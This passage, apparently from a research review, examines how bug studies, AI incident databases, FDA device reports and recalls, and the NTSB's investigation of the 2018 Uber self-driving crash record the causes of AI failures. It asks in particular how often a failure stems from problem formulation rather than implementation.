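A few repository studies have a category for faulty specifications, at least in the instructions that developers write for language models. *When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,268 bugs in agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks. One root cause in its classification is *prompt specification*, meaning that the instructions were unclear or lacked context or requirements. This category accounted for 3.5% of the bugs from Stack Overflow and 4.7% of those from GitHub.

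These percentages are the closest these studies come to measuring the share of specification errors, but the category includes badly formatted prompts, which are arguably implementation faults, and leaves out every requirement that isn't written in a prompt. Islam and colleagues also have a larger category called "requirement violation" (14.1% and 13.0%), but it covers missing or incompatible software packages, not requirements in the sense used here.

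*Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026) gives an even lower figure. Of 409 bugs in toolkits for building agents, eight (2%) were prompt faults. In one, an agent failed to delegate work because its prompt called a parameter "request" instead of "task". That is an error in implementing a sound plan, so the share of specification errors may be below 2%.

Bug reports from toolkits are unlikely to reveal badly formulated problems, because the people who use a toolkit decide what to build with it. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 385 faults from 13,602 issues and repairs. Of these, 234 came from such toolkits and only 37 from finished applications. The leading causes were mismatched data formats (28.0%) and changes in other software packages (21.9%).

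Shah and colleagues then surveyed 145 practitioners, and 83.8% said the taxonomy covered the faults they had encountered. This is good evidence that developers recognise the categories, but weaker evidence about faults that developers don't see, because the researchers recruited respondents from contributors to the same projects and from online developer communities.

One study of conventional software found that requirements accounted for a much higher share. According to *Wait For It* (2019), researchers in 2015 read comments in which programmers admitted to leaving work unfinished or taking shortcuts, and between 5% and 45% of these admissions concerned requirements. But the programmers already knew about these problems, many of which may never have caused a failure.

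### Incidents in running services

Operators' records come closer to deployment failures, because they describe systems in use. Ranganathan and colleagues included every incident in a Microsoft service for running AI models that engineers rated 2 or 2.5 for severity between April and June 2025, on a scale where 0 is the most critical and 4 the least. They sorted the 156 incidents into four categories:

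| Category | Incidents | Common faults |
|---|---|---|
| Inference engine (the software that runs the model) | 94 (60%) | Timeouts, exhausted memory or processors |
| Infrastructure | 31 (20%) | Faulty machines, wrong deployment settings |
| Model configuration | 25 (16%) | Missing or wrong headers, the information attached to a request |
| Operations | 6 (4%) | Faulty alerts, problems while releasing a new version |

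The researchers counted only the factor named first in each incident summary. Under a different rule, some incidents attributed to the engine might have been attributed to the machines it runs on, and vice versa. But no counting rule would be likely to reveal many badly formulated problems, because of how incidents entered the records.

The study's counts of error codes add up to 156, so every incident involved requests that failed with an error. Automatic monitoring detected 115 incidents before a customer reported them. A model with the wrong target variable returns output on time and without an error. About five incidents involved invalid output, but the examples are garbled text and similar faults, not well-formed answers to the wrong question.

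Microsoft's engineers also don't choose what their customers use the models for. If a bank needs to know whether loan applicants will repay but asks a language model whether they write well, the service's records show only successful requests.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, studied systems that combine several AI components, such as a search tool that finds documents and a language model that writes answers from them. They took 97 incidents from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from companies' private reports. They included an incident only if the system had at least two interacting AI components, someone had documented the root cause, and the failure had either visibly affected users or alerted an on-call engineer. They excluded outages at outside providers unless the system's own design had made the effects worse.

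| Where the failure began | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval of documents | 38 | Outdated search index |
| Generation of text | 31 | Invented answers based on irrelevant documents |
| Tools | 29 | One slow tool holding up the whole system |
| Orchestration (coordination of the components) | 28 | Endless retries that cost $2,400 over a weekend |
| Integration | 24 | Components that encode text differently |

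The differences between the categories are modest, and some depend on how incidents were assigned to them. Paul and Nandy write that generation failures often result from poor retrieval earlier in the process. If they had always counted the earliest cause, the number of retrieval incidents would have risen above 38 and the number of generation incidents would have fallen below 31.

Readers cannot check the private reports, and one published example is doubtful. In that example, a comparison reportedly failed because a number changed from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001, but both programming languages involved store these as the same value in their standard number format.

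The study found that 51% of the incidents were silent, meaning the system passed all its health checks while giving wrong or worse answers. Operators took 4.2 days on average to notice these incidents, compared with 12 minutes for a crash. At one company, a scheduled job changed the model that indexed documents but not the one that processed users' questions. The search tool began returning irrelevant documents, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days, until a user complained.

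Operators' records can therefore include failures that set off no alarm. But in that case the system had worked well before, so a user could notice that its answers had become worse. A model with the wrong target variable has had the same fault since launch, so its users have no earlier, better answers to compare. The average of 4.2 days also excludes failures that nobody has discovered yet.

Even if someone discovered a formulation fault, it would be hard to classify under this scheme, because all five categories are parts of the system. For example, a company might build a tool that correctly answers questions about its products when its customers mainly want refunds. No component would have failed, so the incident would have no obvious category.

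### Why a wrong target variable seldom becomes a bug report

A researcher could count the wrong target variable in the hospital's patient-ranking model as a bug only if a nurse noticed that some very ill patients never appear on her list and told the developers, and they agreed that it was a bug. But the program is doing what they designed it to do, so they could reasonably record her complaint as a feature request. Shah and colleagues removed feature requests before drawing their sample, which would exclude her complaint.

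The developers might change the target anyway, under a title such as "Train on nurses' assessments instead of admissions". That title contains none of the nine words that Garcia and colleagues searched for. If their sample did include the change, the closest available label would probably be "incorrect algorithm".

A low share of formulation faults in these records is therefore compatible with very different true shares. Suppose an implementation fault is r times as likely as a formulation fault to enter the record. Then:

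true odds of formulation = recorded odds × r

Islam and colleagues' 4.7% measures faulty prompts rather than problem formulation, but it can serve as an illustrative recorded share. The recorded odds are then 4.7 to 95.3, or about 0.049.

| r | True share of formulation faults |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 20 | 50% |

None of these studies measured r. To estimate it, researchers would need to examine a set of working systems for both kinds of fault, whether or not anyone had complained, and then check which faults were recorded in the tracker.

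## AI incident databases

An *incident database* is a public collection of reported harms and near-harms involving AI systems, drawn mostly from news reports. Unlike an issue tracker, it can include cases where every component worked as designed. For example, if a woman told a newspaper that a hospital's ranking of patients had left her father without visits, her story could become an entry even if the developers thought nothing was wrong.

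The AI Incident Database is one of the largest of these collections. It could contain formulation faults that bug reports miss, but researchers can count those faults only if they can recognise them from journalists' accounts.

### From news report to entry

Early contributors to the AI Incident Database found cases by searching Google for key words and reading the relevant results on the first three pages, according to the database's history of the project. Now anyone can submit an article through a web form. Under the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), an editor then checks that the article describes a specific event in which an AI system helped to cause harm or near-harm to someone. The system counts as a cause unless the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. A near-harm requires some outside intervention.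 For example, a robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts its power counts, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not.

The editor then looks for an existing entry on the same event. For example, if a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, the editor adds the regulator's notice to the original entry. For a new event, the editor creates a numbered entry with a title, a date and a description of about 500 characters, and lists the developer, the deployer, the people harmed and the systems involved.

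The basic incident record has no field for why a system failed. Atherton and McGregor also warn that calling a system "implicated" does not mean anyone has proved a technical defect.

The database's incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The number of separate incidents is probably slightly lower, because editors retire duplicates. In March 2025 the database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, with one to 58 reports per incident (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025, *From Incidents to Insights*).

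Many of these incidents are hard to classify as failures of either formulation or implementation. Atherton sorted the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 by theme, and 64 fell under scams, political influence operations or synthetic sexual images. In most of these cases, someone used a working tool to do harm. In one, scammers reportedly cloned a daughter's voice for a fake kidnapping call.

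Even if developers built a voice-cloning tool exactly as planned, an investigator could call an incident involving it a specification error, arguing that the requirements should have included the speaker's consent. That investigator would attribute a large part of the database to bad specifications, while another would exclude the same incidents as misuse.

### The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy

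Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, a 2023 workshop paper, proposed a way to add likely causes to the entries. Their *Goals, Methods and Failures* taxonomy (GMF) has three sets of labels, which an annotator applies in order:

1. The annotator reads the reports and labels the system's goal, such as translation or face recognition. The reports nearly always make this clear.
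2. The annotator looks up earlier incidents with the same goal to see what technologies those systems used.
3. Drawing on the reports, the earlier incidents and expert knowledge, the annotator labels the technology in this system.
4. The annotator looks up earlier incidents that involved the same technology.
5. The annotator labels one or more technical failures that could have led to the harm.

Annotators mark each label "known" if it almost certainly applies and "potential" if it probably does. They also link the label to a passage from a report and can explain the choice in a comment. There is no fixed list of labels, so annotators add new ones as they need them.

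Pittaras and McGregor illustrate the procedure with Incident 72. A Palestinian man wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. The site's software translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and Israeli police arrested him.

The goal was clearly translation. Earlier incidents with that goal included Google Translate pairing "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy". One report said Facebook had recently moved to neural networks for translation, which supported the technology labels "neural network" and "distributional learning" (learning what words mean from the words around them). Another passage said the many dialects of Arabic make machine translation hard. Experts also know that translation systems do badly in languages with little training data. The annotators inferred two failures from this evidence, "distributional bias" and "limited training data".

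Both labels are plausible, but the evidence for them is a general remark about Arabic, and none of the quoted passages describes the data Facebook used. Even if the labels are right, they don't show whether Facebook chose to train the model on little data or planned to use more but failed to. The police also contributed to the arrest by choosing to act on a machine translation, but a list of technical failures can't include that decision.

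Steps 2 and 4 help annotators interpret reports that give little detail, but they also mean that the labels are not independent. If the first annotators blamed biased data for several translation errors, later annotators will see those labels and may be more likely to choose them again. A high count for one failure could then partly reflect a few early guesses.

For the first 41 incidents, 49% of the labels were "known" and 51% "potential". Incidents received an average of 3.78 failure labels each. Using several labels avoids the arbitrary choice of a single cause, which was a problem in many of the studies of bug reports and operators' records, but readers cannot tell from the totals which failure was the main one.

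### What the failure labels record

The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page listed the five most common failures at each level of confidence in July 2026.

| Known failure | Incidents | Potential failure | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization failure | 68 | Limited dataset | 26 |
| Unsafe exposure or access | 47 | Distributional bias | 25 |
| Lack of transparency | 42 | Generalization failure | 24 |
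| Distributional bias | 39 | Incomplete data attribute capture | 20 |
| Misinformation generation hazard | 36 | Underfitting | 15 |

None of these labels describes a wrong objective or task. Pittaras and McGregor count faults in a system's specifications among the failures they want to record, and annotators can create a label for them. The list shows only the most common labels, so any single label for a wrong objective can apply to at most 36 incidents as a known failure and at most 15 as a potential one.

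Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reported in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that 188 incidents had GMF labels. If at least that many still do, any single label for a wrong objective is recorded as a known failure in at most 36/188, or 19%, of them. Several related labels together could cover more.

That ceiling applies to the labels and provides little evidence about the failures themselves. The goal label comes from press reports, which usually describe what people want from a system rather than what its builders trained it to do. For the hospital's ranking, an annotator would probably write that the goal was to find patients who need visits. The annotator would miss the wrong target from the first step unless a journalist had discovered that the model predicted emergency admissions. After reading that the model overlooked rural patients, the annotator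 would probably choose "distributional bias" or "generalization failure".

Both of those labels can describe either kind of fault. "Incomplete data attribute capture" is perhaps the closest to formulation, since it suggests the data left out something relevant, but that too can happen by design or by accident. Other labels don't name an origin. "Lack of transparency" describes a property that makes a failure hard to diagnose, and "misinformation hazard" describes what a system might produce.

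The counts still have some uses. For example, someone building a translation service can look up what experts think went wrong in earlier ones. But the 68 generalization failures show only that models often handled cases badly, and the cause could lie at any stage of development.

### The MIT causal fields

The AI Incident Database also carries labels from MIT's AI Risk Repository, which combines many published classifications of AI risks. Three of the label fields concern causes. In July 2026 the database's *MIT* page gave totals for 988 incidents, about three-fifths of the incident numbers then in use.

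| Field | Labels and incidents |
|---|---|
| Entity (the main cause of the risk) | AI 699, human 281, other 8 |
| Timing | After deployment 958, before deployment 22, other 8 |
| Intention | Unintentional 560, intentional 416, other 12 |

The label "AI" covers risks that arise from a system's own decisions or actions, such as producing harmful content, and "human" covers actions such as choosing poor training data or misusing a system. The first row therefore doesn't show that technical faults cause 71% of incidents and human decisions 28%. In the hospital, a patient went without a visit because the model ranked him low, which suggests "AI", but people had chosen the target variable, which suggests "human". Both labels would also fit if the cause was a renamed laboratory column, because the model produced the ranking and a person renamed the column.

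The timing field would not separate a wrong target variable from a bug in the training code, even if every label were accurate. Teams usually choose the target and write most of the code before deployment, and the field's definition gives coding errors as an example of a pre-deployment risk. In practice, 97% of the incidents are labelled "after deployment". The annotators seem mostly to have recorded when the harm happened, and a database of harms from systems in use will contain few that happened earlier.

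A researcher studying builders' mistakes could reasonably start with the 560 unintentional cases, because most of the 416 intentional ones presumably involve people who got the harmful result they wanted.

MIT's tracker uses a language model to apply these fields to the database's reports. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a trial in which two experts and eight models classified the same ten incidents. On the causal fields, every model's classifications matched the experts' final decision more often than the experts' initial classifications matched each other. This is encouraging for consistency, although ten incidents is a very small sample. The experts had instructions to use only the reports, so the trial tested only whether models classify press reports as experts do.

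### Developers' concerns and reported failures

Researchers can also classify the entries using their own categories. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) compared the database's contents with the concerns of developers who build software on *pre-trained models*, which others have trained on large amounts of general data. The researchers identified eight kinds of concern in interviews with 16 of these developers, then asked 86 others to rate the importance of each from 1 to 5.

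In January 2025 the researchers downloaded all 874 incidents then in the database. Two of them independently assigned each incident to one or more of the eight kinds. After two practice rounds of 50 incidents and discussion, they reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, which is good but leaves a fair amount of disagreement. They coded the rest in batches of 100, resolving disagreements as they went.

| Concern | Interviewees who raised it | Mean importance in survey | Incidents |
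|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable or fragile model | 8 (50%) | 4.27 | 440 (50.3%) |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 (81%) | 4.24 | 283 (32.4%) |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 (38%) | 4.21 | 270 (30.9%) |
| Malicious use | 5 (31%) | 4.35 | 242 (27.7%) |
| Data for fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) | 7 (44%) | 4.56 | 66 (7.6%) |
| Storage and handling of data | 4 (25%) | 4.35 | 27 (3.1%) |
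| Leaks of private data from the model | 8 (50%) | 4.55 | 18 (2.1%) |
| Data for pre-training | 5 (31%) | 4.52 | 4 (0.5%) |

The largest mismatch concerns data. Developers rated fine-tuning data, leaks and pre-training data as the three most important concerns, yet each appears in fewer than 8% of the incidents. Gao and colleagues explain that data failures are less likely to be reported because the database records what users see. That is surely part of the reason, but the categories also mix causes with effects, and outsiders mostly see effects. If a self-driving car misidentifies an object because of bad training labels, witnesses see an unreliable car, and the incident goes in the first row.

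The opposite mismatch occurs with irresponsible use, which received the lowest rating but appears in 31% of incidents. Gao and colleagues conclude that developers pay it too little attention. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the lowest and highest ratings are only 0.35 points apart, so the survey respondents considered everything important. The developers also worked on different systems from those in the database. Among the interviewees, 81% had worked with language and 38% with images or video, whereas language systems were involved in 38% of incidents and image and video systems in 43%.

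None of the eight categories covers choosing the wrong target variable. The researchers derived the categories from the interviews, so they cover only problems that interviewees raised. The closest category is irresponsible or unintended use, which includes companies that automated layoffs without human oversight. Letting a system dismiss people by itself is a matter of problem formulation because it is a decision about what the system is for.

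But the same category includes users who rely too much on a chatbot or try to provoke it with unsafe questions, and a system with a badly chosen proxy would probably be classed as unreliable or biased instead. So the 31% is neither an estimate of the share of formulation faults nor an upper limit on it.

### What press reports leave out

The database's creators modeled it on aviation, where investigators establish in detail what went wrong in an accident and the whole industry can learn from it. Turri and Dzombak (2022), in *Why We Need to Know More*, compared three databases of AI systems and incidents with this practice and found that the databases did not record enough about the causes of harm.

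Turri and Dzombak distinguish the observable features of an incident from its underlying factors. To identify those factors, an investigator might need the system's inputs and outputs, its training and test data, and a log of every data change and retraining. News articles rarely include any of these. Turri and Dzombak add that findings about causes are harder to apply from one AI system to another than from one aircraft to another. Two airlines may fly planes with the same faulty part, but AI failures have so far tended to be specific to one system and its setting.

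The change log is especially useful for finding where a failure originated. Without one, an investigator cannot tell whether the hospital's model had overlooked rural patients since launch or only since someone changed the laboratory feed. A failure present since launch points to the target or the sample.

Richards and colleagues agree that the database has fallen short of its original purpose, because it depends on the media and has no investigators of its own. In 2023 its editors began recording official responses from developers and deployers to obtain better information, but only 5.8% of new incidents since then have received a response, and a response may contain little more than an acknowledgement. Richards and colleagues therefore use the entries to study how companies, victims and lawmakers react after a failure, a question for which news reports are much better evidence. They found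 tentative signs that organisations harmed by AI receive more substantial responses than individuals do.

Richards and colleagues also write that no incidents had labels based on expert speculation. This seems to be wrong, since Paeth and colleagues had already counted 188 incidents with labels from GMF, a taxonomy designed for informed guesses. The two data tables that Richards and colleagues analysed may not have included these labels.

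Paeth and colleagues, who include several of the database's editors, reply that some uncertainty would remain even if the law forced companies to report. A developer may not know how a customer adapted a model, and someone may have lost or destroyed the logs. It may also be impossible to establish whether the harm would have happened without the system. Aviation and cybersecurity have kept useful records despite similar gaps. Paeth and colleagues propose recording the uncertainty openly, as the GMF taxonomy does with its two levels of confidence, so that annotators can revise a label when more information appears.

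This is a good argument for keeping the database and labelling guesses as guesses, but it is less help to anyone who wants to count causes, because "known" records only an annotator's confidence. A useful check would be to compare the labels annotators assigned from the first press reports with the findings of later official investigations into the same incidents.

Paeth and colleagues also note that many incidents involve no technical failure, such as deepfakes or the harm that a recommendation system may do to society while working as intended. They suggest that annotators need not apply the GMF taxonomy to such incidents. That is sensible for a taxonomy of technical failures, but a recommender that successfully maximises the wrong thing has a formulation fault. If annotators leave out such cases, the GMF counts will understate the number of formulation faults.

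### From counts to rates

Reports of AI incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, as Booth (2026) wrote in TIME, citing the database. That doesn't establish that AI systems became more dangerous, because people were also using many more of them. Three quantities determine the number of entries:

recorded incidents = systems in use × harmful failures per system × share of failures recorded

Suppose an incident database has 40 incidents involving chatbots and 10 involving hiring software. If companies run 20,000 chatbots and 1,000 hiring tools, there are two recorded incidents per 1,000 chatbots and ten per 1,000 hiring tools. Now suppose that one chatbot failure in ten reaches the database but only one hiring failure in 50, because applicants seldom learn why they were rejected. The true rates are then 20 failures per 1,000 chatbots and 500 per 1,000 hiring tools, so hiring tools fail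 25 times as often even though they have a quarter as many entries.

Exposure is sometimes better measured by how much systems are used than by how many there are. A car that drives all day has more chances to crash than one that stays in a garage. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers who study self-driving cars use mileage for this reason. The AI Incident Database's own account of air safety also uses distance, reporting that deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. The database has no comparable total for AI systems. To learn whether systems with proxy targets are especially dangerous, a researcher would need to know how many systems have such targets, including those that never made the news.

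The share of failures that reach the database also depends on its editors. While preparing the mid-2026 entries, Atherton noticed reports of manipulated videos around Kosovo's election and searched back through the local press. As a result, at least 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

Entries also vary in how much harm they cover. One covers all the Dutch families whom the authorities wrongly accused of benefit fraud with the help of a discriminatory algorithm, a scandal that brought down the government. Another covers a robotaxi that hit an open car door. A system with the wrong target variable can harm thousands of people over several years and still produce a single entry, whereas separate crashes usually get separate entries.

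Estimating the proportion of failures that began in problem formulation doesn't require the number of systems in use, as estimating a failure rate would. As with bug reports, the estimate depends on how likely each kind of fault is to be recorded, and the editorial rules make both formulation and implementation faults less likely to be recorded. Atherton and McGregor exclude ordinary service outages, however many users they affect, unless there is a serious consequence, so most of the Microsoft incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues classified would probably not qualify.

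Under the rules, a statistical disparity with no identifiable events also counts as an "issue" rather than an incident. If researchers showed that the hospital's ranking gave rural patients fewer visits but could not identify particular cases, an editor might well file their study as an issue. Atherton and McGregor acknowledge that the database probably under-represents harms that occur inside private organisations or as part of ordinary administration, and an overlooked patient who never learns that the ranking exists cannot tell a journalist about it.

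## Regulators' records and accident investigations

The law requires some organisations to report failures, including those the press has not covered. In the United States, companies that make or import medical devices, and hospitals that use them, must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a device may have caused a death or serious injury. Manufacturers must also report any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. After some transport accidents, investigators go further and examine a system's recordings, its design and the company that built it.

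### Reports on medical devices

The FDA publishes reports of adverse events involving medical devices in a database called MAUDE. One detailed classification of their causes covers 266 events between January 2015 and October 2021, involving 25 devices that use machine learning. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, cites these events as evidence that such devices can contribute to harm, but warns that the reports can't be used to reliably estimate how often they do.

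Two researchers independently assigned each event to one category, based on the root cause that the reporter named or the most significant factor leading up to the event. Problems with the data entering the device accounted for 218 events (82%). Another 28 (11%) arose inside the device, 25 of them from algorithm errors, and 18 (7%) came from the way people used it.

Most of the events behind the 82% were mechanical problems, so the figure is not strong support for the view that most failures begin with data. In 203 of the 218 events, the device captured no data, often because a scanner's arm moved unexpectedly, a part broke or the machine would not start. A single model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports. Only 15 events (6%) involved flawed data, such as images with a portion cut off.

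Forty-three events harmed someone. Problems with use led to harm in 10 of 18 cases, and problems with the device in 33 of 248:

(10/18) ÷ (33/248) ≈ 0.56 ÷ 0.13 ≈ 4.2

The 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from 2.5 to 7. Part of the difference may come from reporting, because a manufacturer must report a dangerous malfunction even if it hurt nobody, whereas a clinician who enters a wrong setting and harms nobody has little reason to tell anyone.

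Some of the use problems could also be formulation faults. A home heart monitor displayed a normal rhythm for five people who were having heart attacks. The monitor detects irregular rhythms, and its label says it cannot detect a heart attack, so the manufacturer attributed these events to user error. But one of the five, who had a completely blocked artery, delayed going to hospital because of the result. An investigator could argue that people who buy a heart monitor will use it to decide whether they need an ambulance, and that the company should have designed it with that in mind. The fault would then be in the choice of task, not in how the algorithm performed it.

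Manufacturers wrote 241 of the 266 reports. They know their devices best, but they also have an interest in how they describe the cause. Some wrote that a device had worked as designed and blamed the user, which does not rule out a specification error.

The FDA's reporting system makes some faults hard to record. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023. The system classifies each event as a malfunction, an injury or a death, and 91% were malfunctions. Babic and colleagues point out that the FDA's usual idea of a malfunction does not cover a model that performs badly on patients unlike those in its training data, deteriorates as the population changes, or is biased against a racial group. It would not cover a wrong target variable either.

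None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, which might have shown that a hospital was using the device on an unusual population. Most of the reports concerned two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor. The study of 266 events excluded blood glucose meters because the researchers found no evidence in the approval documents that the meters used machine learning. The apparent causes of AI failures therefore depend partly on which products an analyst counts as AI.

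Readers of medical device reports often cannot tell whether the AI was involved. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports and found that 108 (25.2%) were potentially related to AI, while 148 (34.5%) contained too little information to judge.

### Recalls of AI devices

A company that recalls a device has to investigate the cause and give its reasons. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) counted 162 recalls of AI devices by FDA cause category in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*.

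| Cause category | Recalls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Software design | 68 | 42% |
| Still under investigation by the company | 37 | 23% |
| Device design | 13 | 8% |
| Process design | 11 | 7% |
| Process control | 11 | 7% |
| Changes to software | 7 | 4% |
| Use error | 2 | 1% |
| All others | 13 | 8% |

Software design and device design together account for half of the recalls, but "design" covers both formulation and implementation. A company might design software to flag only large tumours when doctors need to find small ones, or choose the right size but design a faulty way to measure it. Chen, Teng and colleagues write that many recalls result from unstated assumptions in the algorithm, for example about diagnostic thresholds, but they don't count these cases. The 42% is also provisional, and would rise to 65% if bad software design turned out to be the cause in every open investigation.

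Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, grouped 182 recalls of 60 devices by symptom. They counted 109 recalls for diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 for delays or loss of function. These categories don't show where a failure originated, since bad training labels and coding mistakes can both make a model miss tumours. Lee and colleagues also found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Clinical testing can expose both wrong targets and faulty code, so this finding doesn't show which of them caused the recalls.

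In the FDA's categories, which record the stated cause of each recall, only two of 162 recalls fall under use error. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, where they conclude that usage problems most often triggered recalls. Companies had recalled 43 of the 903 devices they studied, and usage problems were the most common kind reported for the recalled devices, affecting 12 of them. But their data show only that someone had reported a usage problem with the device by August 2024, not that the company recalled it for that reason. A device could also have several kinds of problem.

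### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, using the car's sensor data, video from inside the car, phone records and interviews. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives far more detail than most accounts of an AI failure.

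Uber's earlier incident records gave little warning. They listed 37 crashes and other incidents in automated driving since September 2016, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. Uber also asked its operators to log *disengagements*, when automated driving stops. An operator who had taken control could mark the event as "Critical", meaning potentially hazardous, or "Autonomy", usually meaning odd but harmless behaviour. The labels recorded severity, not cause. An operator who braked for someone crossing between junctions would probably have pressed "Critical". An engineer counting those entries would not have learned that the software had no goal for people who cross there.

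The sensor data allowed investigators to reconstruct the last six seconds.

| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object and predicted that she would stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "unknown", predicting either no movement or travel along the next lane |
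| 2.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Returned to "unknown" and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Reclassified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Gave up control when the operator turned the wheel |

The car hit her at 39 mph. Decisions about prediction, tracking, braking and supervision all contributed.

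The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for that kind of object, such as following the lane for a car. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still use a pedestrian's speed to predict that she would cross, but only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

Each time the software changed its classification of an object, it stopped using the object's past positions. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the system therefore repeatedly treated her as a new object with no history of movement.

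Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The software also limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. If braking within those limits could not prevent a collision, the software would not brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies.

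These rules interacted. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43 mph, about 22 metres from the point of impact. Removing the delay alone would have changed little, because the software would still have planned only a gradual slowdown. If it had instead braked at once as hard as its limits allowed, the impact speed would have been roughly 35 mph. If the braking had also built up as fast as Uber allowed after the crash, the speed would have been roughly 23 mph. (These estimates use the recorded speeds and a maximum deceleration of 7 m/s², reached at a rate of 5 m/s³ in the first case and 20 m/s³ in the second.)

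Volvo simulated its own braking system with 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming perfect sensors. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

Uber expected the operator, the final safeguard, to take over in an emergency. The software did not alert her when the delay began. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. Uber had recently reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it seldom checked video of them working. The checks it did make between April 2017 and February 2018 found 18 operators who had broken its phone policy.

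### Formulation, implementation or neither

The crash was a formulation failure if the decisive mistake was in what Uber wanted the software to predict. The list of goals the software could predict did not include crossing the road away from a crosswalk, so even a perfect implementation of the list would have left out what Herzberg was doing. Uber could have foreseen the problem, because it trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and the operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them. After the crash, Uber added crossing between junctions to the list.

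The failure was one of implementation if the task was to predict the movement of everything near the road. That task was sound, but the software failed to recognise a person pushing a bicycle and then discarded her tracking history, which was evidence of where she was going. Uber had designed the software to discard that history, so this was a specification error rather than a coding mistake, but the error was in how the engineers carried out the task rather than in their choice of task.

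The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, rather than a failure of formulation or implementation. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It reasoned that a test system will have faults, so safety depends on the safeguards around it. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact. Someone who counts supervision as part of running the system could still call this an implementation failure. But the NTSB also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, which fit neither category.

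The NTSB's choice makes sense for an agency that wants companies to test unfinished cars safely. An engineer trying to make the next version handle jaywalkers would learn more from the missing goal and the lost history. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. But Uber had changed several parts of the system by then, so this result doesn't show which fault mattered most.

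### Whether deeper investigation favours formulation

In this case, investigation revealed a formulation fault that an incident database built from early news reports would probably have missed. A reporter at the scene could have learned that the car was driving itself, that the operator was distracted and that Herzberg was not on a crosswalk, but only someone with access to the design could have discovered that the software gave jaywalkers no goal.

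It also revealed many other faults. In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, Macrae (2022) coded 48 documents about the crash, including official reports, company papers and in-depth journalism. He sorted the sources of risk into five domains: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (concerning knowledge) and cultural. Richards and colleagues count 24 sources of risk in his analysis.

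Many of the additional findings concern how Uber ran its tests. For example, new software could go onto public roads without passing a fixed set of track tests, and staff who saw a danger could not halt testing. A track test with a pedestrian crossing between junctions might have exposed the missing goal, the unstable classifications or both, so the lack of such a test isn't evidence for either explanation.

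Fuller investigation of the Uber crash clearly found more causes, but there is little reason to think it increased the share due to problem formulation. The crash is a single example, and Macrae was looking for social and organisational sources of risk, so his method was likely to find more of those. An investigator examining how Uber chose its prediction task might have divided the one formulation fault into several.

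### European rules on reporting causes

European regulators have begun to ask for the causes of AI incidents as well as descriptions of harm. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, report that the third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for companies to describe the chain of events behind an incident and analyse its root causes. The EU had not yet explained how to carry out that analysis or what information to use.

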